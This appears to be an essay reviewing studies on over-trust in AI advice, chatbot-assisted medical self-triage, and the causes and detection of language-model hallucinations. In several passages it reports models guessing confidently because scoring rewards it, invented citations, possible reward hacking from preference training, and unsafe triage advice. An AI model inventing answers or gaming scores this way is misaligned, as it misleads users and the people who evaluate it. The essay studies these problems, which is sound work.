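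Unpaid participants with AI scored about what they would have scored by copying the AI's answers. Two of the 18 recorded answers match ones the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer would get about 11% right on average. The unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4 got between 7% and 11%.

Payment somewhat reduced how often people asked for advice, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. With AI available, payment raised accuracy by five to seven points in every study. It raised abstention only in Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared beside each question. Even in those studies, people with AI abstained far less than people without it. The researchers did not record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from web searches.

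Applying the payment rule to the published shares of correct answers and abstentions gives an estimated average loss over the six questions of 36 to 39 cents for people with AI and 3 to 7 cents for people without it. Abstaining on all six would have cost nothing.

In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now do in search engines. The results were almost the same as in Study 3. People in the earlier studies had requested advice on most questions, so when it was shown automatically, people saw only a little more of it. Still, people who never ask for an AI's opinion also seem to be affected by it.

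### Was it reasonable to trust the AI?

The main objection to these experiments is that participants may have been reasonable to follow the advice, given what they knew at the time. On most subjects, a chatbot's answers are usually more accurate than an ordinary person's, and nobody told the participants that this one would be wrong at least half the time.

Shaw and Nave accept some of this, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), their own university's account of the research, also says that deferring may be "entirely rational" on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw says the studies demonstrate the effect cleanly on structured puzzles but don't cover all the ways people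 use AI.

The results of Study 1 strengthen the objection. Someone who copied every chatbot answer without reading the puzzles would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the 45.8% that people scored alone. Participants with the chatbot averaged about 51% across its right and wrong answers. If they had behaved the same way whatever its error rate, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. So it is hard to call their reliance a mistake overall, even though it hurt them on particular puzzles. Their confidence is harder to defend, since it rose by 11.7 points while their accuracy rose by only about 5.

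The film experiments answer this part of the objection. The AI was less accurate about these details than the participants were, so deferring to it lowered their scores. In the unpaid part of Study 2, people with AI got 17.6 fewer answers right per 100 questions than people without it. Some of them must have replaced answers they knew, or could have guessed, with the AI's.

A philosophical paper, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), defends a "total evidence" account of when to defer, in which a person weighs an AI's opinion with everything else they know rather than letting it replace that knowledge. Someone who remembers red and white shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham* should therefore count that memory as evidence against an AI that says yellow. But if the memory is faint and the person thinks it has only an even chance of being right, while the AI is right nine times in ten, the AI's answer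 is still more likely to be correct.

The film experiments do not answer the other part of the objection, that participants had no reason to expect so many errors. Marcoccia and colleagues did not warn participants about the AI's accuracy or give them feedback on it. People could not see that the AI was wrong, so they would presumably have followed it just as often if it had been right, and the same behaviour would then have looked sensible. It was also reasonable to expect a chatbot to know the answers. When the researchers put the six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but got most of the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually right.

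Even the fall in abstention may have been a reasonable response to a mistaken belief. Under the payment rule, answering pays when a person is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. Those without AI averaged 37.7% and still answered 79% of the questions, which suggests that they guessed too freely. These averages don't show how confidence varied between questions, but they give little support to the idea that people abstain wisely when they don't have AI.

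Shaw and Nave argue that Study 3 helps to separate sensible deference from surrender, because feedback should weaken trust in a chatbot that keeps making mistakes. People with feedback and payment still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers. However, each person had only six puzzles with the chatbot available. If it was wrong on three and the person opened the chat about half the time, as in the earlier studies, they saw only one or two wrong answers, with no feedback before the first, which is very little evidence on which to stop trusting a chatbot.

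Jones and colleagues provide a stronger test. In their first experiment, some students learned four times in a row that the AI had been wrong, and later rated it as often incorrect. Yet on the last question, which they had felt unsure about, 61% switched to its answer, while the researchers estimated that about 40% would have done so by chance. Some people evidently go on deferring after they have good reason to stop. The objection therefore excuses only part of the behaviour in these experiments, though a large part, since feedback made such a large difference.

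Planted errors may exaggerate the harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a model's real errors on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. By contrast, people with Shaw and Nave's chatbot lost about 15 points when it was wrong. The difference may come from the errors themselves, or from showing two answers, which leaves people a choice to make.

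### Telling people where a model fails

If people follow wrong answers largely because they expect them to be right, giving them a more accurate expectation should help. Telling them only that an AI can be wrong does not seem to be enough. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues told students that the advisor "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. In the second experiment, where students got no feedback, 89% still sided with an AI on the last question after it had been wrong on the previous four. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot giving random advice disagreed with them, although the researchers had told them it could be wrong.

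A general warning, like an overall error rate, does not tell people which answers to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where a model tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is still limited. In one study covering three kinds of task, these descriptions helped people verify errors and rely on the AI more appropriately.

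Signal detection theory shows how much such a description could help a reviewer whose skill stays the same. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and 60 of the errors are among 120 answers about visual details in films. The reviewer has a d′ of 1.2, like Shaw and Nave's paid group, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If the reviewer knows only that 10% of all answers are wrong, the best policy is to reject very few answers, which catches about 11 of the 100 errors and discards about 7 right answers. If the reviewer also knows that half of the film answers are wrong, the best policy is to be stricter with those answers, which raises the totals to about 45 errors caught and 17 right answers discarded.

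For the film questions, the description could be a single sentence saying that the model often invents visual details. People could then rely on their own memory or say that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest further research on teaching users how and when models fail, but did not test this themselves. The description would need regular updating, because one that was accurate for Step 3.5 Flash would have led users of the newer models to reject answers to the same questions even though most of those answers were right.

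## Members of the public using chatbots to judge medical symptoms

In the experiments with puzzles and films, researchers wrote the questions and the AI received each one in full. People who feel ill have to write their own questions, often without knowing which symptoms matter. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

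### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The scenarios included irrelevant details, as real cases do. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

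Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers counted a response as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' lists, even if it also named wrong ones. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

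| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

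The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of no more than about 48% for the control group.

The chatbots made no reliable difference to whether people chose the right course of action, which matters more to a patient. About 43% of responses were right across the groups, and people tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The models alone were also less accurate here, choosing correctly 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

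Unlike in the puzzle and film experiments, people with a chatbot were no more confident than the control group. Those who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### What users left out

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which a doctor would have asked about.

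Omissions explain only part of the fall from 95% to 69%. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for relevant conditions, whereas users could ask anything. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to mention. The models also misused information that users gave them. In two conversations, the model focused on one term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia", and in two others it started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

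The most dangerous failure came in the scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so it was reasonable for that word to make the advice more urgent. But the advice to lie down was wrong even for the symptoms the first person described, because those symptoms can also indicate meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. The first person had no obvious way to notice the mistake, because rest in a dark room is familiar advice for a bad headache and gave no sign that one missing word had changed the answer.

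### What users did with the suggestions

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. So at least half of the people who saw a relevant suggestion did not use it. Under the study's scoring rule, someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, twice what users achieved. But most of the conditions on that list would have been wrong, so it would not have helped them decide where to go for help.

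The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were correct. This comparison is the study's most direct measure of how well non-experts sort good advice from bad, because it starts from the suggestions people received, which already reflect any harm from information they had left out. If people had picked from the suggestions at random, about 34% of their final conditions would have been correct, so their own judgement added less than five percentage points.

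The same figures give a rough estimate of the users' d′. If every condition a user listed came from the chatbot, users dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.3, close to that of the unpaid group in Shaw and Nave's puzzle study. This estimate may be too high, because Bean and colleagues separately report averages for the number of relevant conditions people named that are somewhat lower than this calculation implies. Those averages would put d′ near zero.

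The comparison has limits, partly because some of the conditions on users' final lists were probably their own ideas. It also doesn't show why users left correct suggestions off their lists. They may have judged a suggestion unlikely, missed it in a long reply or thought one condition was enough. Finally, the comparison covers only the names of conditions, and a user can name the wrong one but still make the right decision. For example, someone who wrongly suspects meningitis when they have a brain haemorrhage will still go to hospital.

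Some users corrected the chatbot. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Patients can often catch this kind of error without medical knowledge, because they know their own symptoms and can see when a reply does not fit. Another user appears to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. That is a better check than asking the chatbot whether it is sure, because the result depends on facts the chatbot has not yet been given. Two others seem to have treated the model like a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

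An earlier trial almost entirely removed the problem of omissions because the researchers entered the full symptom descriptions into ChatGPT themselves. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people in Germany real patients' descriptions of their own symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw ChatGPT's advice on the case, and chose again. Accuracy still did not improve. It was 54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after.

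Besides poor sorting, another possible explanation is that the advice itself was too cautious. People correctly recognised 16.3% of the cases suited to self-care before reading ChatGPT's reply and 8.1% afterwards. Most people (83%) kept their first choice whatever the advice. Of 36 who began with the right answer and received wrong advice, 22 kept their answer, but that may have been the same reluctance to change rather than good judgement.

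A second group in the trial saw advice from Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, and the group's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. In an earlier test, Ada had been right on 19 of the same 27 cases, or about 70%. So people without medical training can benefit from advice they could not have worked out themselves, and the failure with ChatGPT was not inevitable.

### Whether lay readers can spot inaccurate answers

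Other researchers have tested lay readers' judgement separately, by showing them finished answers and asking what they think. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025 under a slightly different title), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

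Four physicians rated the AI's answers, classing 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. If every low-accuracy answer counts as wrong, readers caught 13% of the errors and rejected 5% of the good answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. This may slightly understate how well they did, because an answer could be classed as low accuracy when most of the physicians had only rated it "maybe".

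Readers may have given the doctors' answers low marks because they found them harder to understand. They rated the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers. Readers who can't judge the medical content may use the clarity of the writing as a guide to its quality. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found something similar with newer systems. Five physicians rated ChatGPT's answers clearly above those of Gemini and Claude, while ten lay raters liked all three about equally. Lay raters also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, these findings are only suggestive.

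Readers did much better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), an online survey that asked 115 people about 15 chatbot replies, ten accurate and five inaccurate, on five common complaints. Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of their ratings of inaccurate replies and 14% of their ratings of accurate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. They still endorsed the inaccurate advice 23% of the time.

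The survey's design made errors easier to catch. An AI tool wrote the inaccurate replies on request, so they may have been more obviously wrong than the mistakes a chatbot makes unprompted. The replies also came in a fixed order, with each inaccurate one between two accurate ones on the same complaint, so readers had just seen accurate advice to compare it with. The authors, not clinicians, decided which replies were accurate.

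Even so, their success depended heavily on the complaint. They rejected the bad advice 77% of the time for heartburn and 71% of the time for a child's high fever, but only 42% of the time for chest pain and for headache with disturbed vision. Many adults have dealt with heartburn or a feverish child, which may explain the difference. If so, people are worst at spotting bad advice about symptoms they have never dealt with, which are also the ones they are most likely to need advice about.

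### What a newer model would change

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old. No team seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is a Chinese trial registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compares people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine, according to Veeva's listing. Its results do not appear to be public yet.

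Newer models make fewer errors on medical questions. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports hallucination rates on such questions of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5. Judging urgency remains harder. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 27 of 28 emergencies but chose the correct urgency level, out of four, in only 59.8% of cases.

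All these tests leave out the user, and Bean and colleagues found that such tests poorly predict how well real people will do. On some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced their participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they succeeded on different scenarios.

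A better model could help most with details users leave out, because it can prompt for them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a Google study, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots. One was the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, which included no questions in 90% of its first replies. The other was a version trained to seek missing details, which included specific questions in 88%. People found this version more helpful and better tailored to them, and had longer conversations with it about the causes of symptoms. The study did not measure whether they reached better conclusions.

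A chatbot's questions also don't help if users ignore them. In an earlier round of the same research, the questions appeared within or after long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The final version put the answer in a separate column so that the questions stood out. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched a chatbot interview patients at one hospital. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but in up to six conversations they stepped in with a correction or an addition. Because every patient used the chatbot, the study can't show whether it elicited more information than patients would have volunteered.

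Fixing the models' omissions alone would only have brought users in the Oxford experiment roughly level with the control group. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and users had still included only half of those conditions in their final answers, about 48% of users would have named one.

It is less clear how much a better model would help users choose among its suggestions. Such a model should make fewer wrong suggestions, and if 80% of the conditions it mentioned were correct, even a user who picked one at random would usually be right. But users would be no better at recognising the remaining errors, and after a run of good advice they might have less reason to look for them.

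Medical knowledge seems to make a large difference at this stage. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases differed from the Oxford ones, so the results are not directly comparable. But medical students are far better equipped than most patients to give a model the relevant facts and to recognise a plausible diagnosis.

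For people without that training, the form of the answer may matter more than further gains in the model's medical knowledge. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". The chatbot's reply contains relevant medical information, but the user next needs to answer a few questions about the dizziness, and those come at the end. A more knowledgeable model could make this worse by adding more possible causes, all of them correct, before the questions.

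## Whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

People who can't judge a medical answer on its merits would be safer if the chatbot marked the answers most likely to be wrong. Whether a model can do that depends partly on why it gives wrong answers. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the paper, models hallucinate because some facts are too rare in the text they learn from and because the tests developers use reward guessing.

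### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. It picks up whatever follows a pattern, which is why models rarely misspell words. A birthday follows no pattern, so the model can get it right only by luck or because the text contained it. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

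To estimate how often this should happen, they used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. If questions about birthdays follow the same distribution as the text, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. The model will get nearly all of those wrong, since only one of 365 possible dates is right. A newly pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if its training text contained no false statements.

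This is a special case of a more general result. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a certain threshold. Then

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{sorting error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibration at that threshold. For birthdays the middle term is tiny. Pretraining also keeps δ small, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low predicts text less well. So if sorting by the model's probabilities misplaces 10% of the statements, the model must produce errors about 20% of the time. It could avoid them by giving up calibration, as a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would.

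A calibrated model that has not learned a person's birthday spreads its probability thinly over many dates, which is a clear sign that its answer is a guess. The reader does not see this because the output contains only one date.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be a useful assistant, and they could then teach it to say "I don't know" rather than guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

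Their remedy is to make errors cost points and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to earn

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is above zero only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

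Changing the penalty for wrong answers can reverse how models rank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain summary of the research, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns show scores calculated from its figures under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
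|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

Accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it makes almost three times as many errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, adds an experiment that shows how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. Without being told to guess, the model answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When the researchers told it to make its best guess every time, it answered almost all of them. Right answers rose from 16.0% of all questions to 21.8%, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Assuming its other answers stayed much the same, it got only about 9% of the extra questions right, so it had evidently been declining the questions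 it was most likely to get wrong.

Models are better at choosing which questions to decline than at choosing how many to decline. Four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) were also told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, which is the score for declining every question. At a penalty of 3, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

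### Objections to this account

Rare facts can't explain every hallucination. Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, even though authors' websites, reading lists and other publications mention the same real books and articles many times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*: models often make mistakes about facts they state correctly when asked directly.

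The evidence about incentives is also incomplete. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of hallucinations but do not separate the two in an experiment. Showing that scoring causes hallucinations would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Telling an already trained model about a penalty shows only that it can adjust its behaviour.

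Developers may have commercial reasons to prefer a model that answers. Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks AI companies have no economic incentive to fix hallucinations. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the computer scientist Dan Klein says developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, none of which is the same as truth. If Xing and Klein are right, new scoring rules on public tests would change less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

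Another objection concerns what the theory counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version, a fact is anything that can appear in the kind of document the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so the actual error rate could be higher than the theory's minimum.

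Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know". The two positions are compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know". For someone checking outputs, an admission of ignorance is much less dangerous than an invented answer.

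### Grading a warning signal

Any signal that is supposed to mark doubtful answers needs testing for calibration and discrimination, the two properties that the opening section set out. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

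$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, and gives 40 answers at 70% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

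Researchers measure discrimination with the AUC from the opening section, often called AUROC, which is the probability that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one. In this example it is about 0.59, not much better than chance. Relabelling the two bands as 80% and 65% would cut the calibration error to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.59, because the answers would stay in the same order. Developers can therefore fix poor calibration afterwards if they have enough graded answers. Poor discrimination is harder to fix because doing so requires new information about which answers are wrong.

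Calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero.

### Where a signal can come from

The most direct evidence of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to each word as it wrote. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer. A low result may mean that the model was guessing, or that the same answer could be phrased in many ways. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "The capital is Paris" 45%, it gives their shared meaning 95%, which is much higher than the figure for either phrasing. Users also may not have access to these probabilities. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) ran five models through a commercial cloud service for *Wrong with Confidence*, and the service left the probability fields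 empty every time.

A model can also express doubt in words. Sadi and colleagues asked models 142 factual questions and looked for unprompted hedges such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Using hedges to predict errors gave an AUROC of 0.56. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a reader who rejected every hedged answer would have had a d′ of about 0.5, close to that of the lay readers who judged GPT-3's medical answers in the study by Shekar and colleagues.

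Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% for the complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, not reliably more than the 22.3% they hedged when they got complete questions wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. The study used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the leading commercial models may do better.

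Asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gives a finer signal than its spontaneous hedging. But the rating comes from the same model as the answer, as did ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was a real case.

Repeated answers offer another clue. If a model is guessing at a birthday, it will probably guess differently next time. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, turns this into a number. The user samples several answers to the same question, and a language model groups those that mean the same thing, so that differences in phrasing do not count as disagreement. The entropy of the groups is

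$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. Ten different answers would give 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

A simpler check of this kind worked fairly well in the SimpleQA experiments. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four larger models answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers were consistent. They counted inconsistent pairs as abstentions. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that errors fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The check caught about two-thirds of the errors and discarded about one in seven right answers. Across the four models, d′ was between about 1.0 and 1.5, two to three times the figure for hedging, though hedging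 was measured on different questions and models. The check also takes more computation than answering each question once.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's numerical activity as it answers to predict whether the answer is right. The probe can pick up information that does not appear in the model's text. But it learns from examples that people have marked right or wrong, and it may not work on kinds of error missing from those examples. Naboulsi cites research by Wen and colleagues in which a probe trained on deliberately misleading answers did not detect answers that misled people unintentionally.

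All these signals come from the model itself. A checker can instead compare the answer with outside evidence, such as a document, a database or a search result, as the opposing lawyers did in *Mata*. This can expose an error that the model repeats every time with high confidence, if the evidence exists and the checker finds the relevant part.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Hu and colleagues built a test, Scientist QA, on which agreement between answers is very little indication of whether they are correct. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One example asks the model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, given that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may still choose Einstein because its training text links him so strongly with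 relativity.

The researchers also asked the model separately about the facts that decided each question. With little time for reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of the main questions wrong, and in 61% of those errors it answered both separate questions correctly. When the researchers included both scientists' profiles in the question, the model's error rate fell to 0.2%. So most of these errors came from failing to use a fact the model could state, which is a different problem from the unseen birthday.

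The researchers then compared ways of detecting errors made by a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each method's AUROC on all usable questions and on those where the model could state both relevant facts.

| Method | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Two other methods based on uncertainty | 0.55–0.58 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Three methods based on internal activity | 0.57–0.66 | 0.57–0.73 |
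| One-sided evidence check | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Evidence check that contrasts the two candidates | 0.99 | 0.93 |

An AUROC of 0.53 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1, and an AUROC of 0.81 to a d′ of about 1.2, under the same bell-curve assumptions used for reviewers.

Semantic entropy did poorly because the model often made these errors confidently. If a strong association leads it to name the wrong scientist, it will tend to name the same scientist in the next nine samples, and the entropy will be close to zero, as it would be for a right answer. The test makes this worse by offering only two names, so even random guesses will often match. But in SimpleQA, a model that doesn't know a date or a name has many possible wrong answers and is less likely to give the same one twice. Agreement between samples is therefore a better guide to errors caused by missing facts than to errors caused by a strong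 but misleading association.

The evidence checks did better because they received the scientists' full profiles after the model had answered, and those profiles contain the fact that settles the question. Hu and colleagues warn against treating this as a like-for-like comparison. The result shows how much a reliable source can help, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have recognised its own error. In ordinary use, someone first has to find a source as good as those profiles.

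### What training on human preferences changes

In one stage of training most chatbots, people compare answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that because raters often prefer fluent, confident answers, this process can reward a plausible made-up answer more than an admission that the chatbot doesn't know.

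GPT-4 provides some evidence that later training harms calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward). This fits the theory, because pretraining directly rewards accurate probabilities and training on preferences does not. But the comparison covers only one old model, and it can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of other changes made after pretraining.

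How much this harms a reviewer depends on how the probabilities change. If training inflates them all but keeps their order, a developer can correct the scale, as in the worked example above. But if training pushes the probabilities of both right and wrong answers to near certainty, rescaling can't separate them again.

Naboulsi looked for a similar effect in citations. He asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about court cases and about scientific and medical literature. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in base models, which have only had pretraining, and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations sharply increased invented citations in the further-trained models but not in the base models. He also built a model that judged answers only by superficial features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It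 preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

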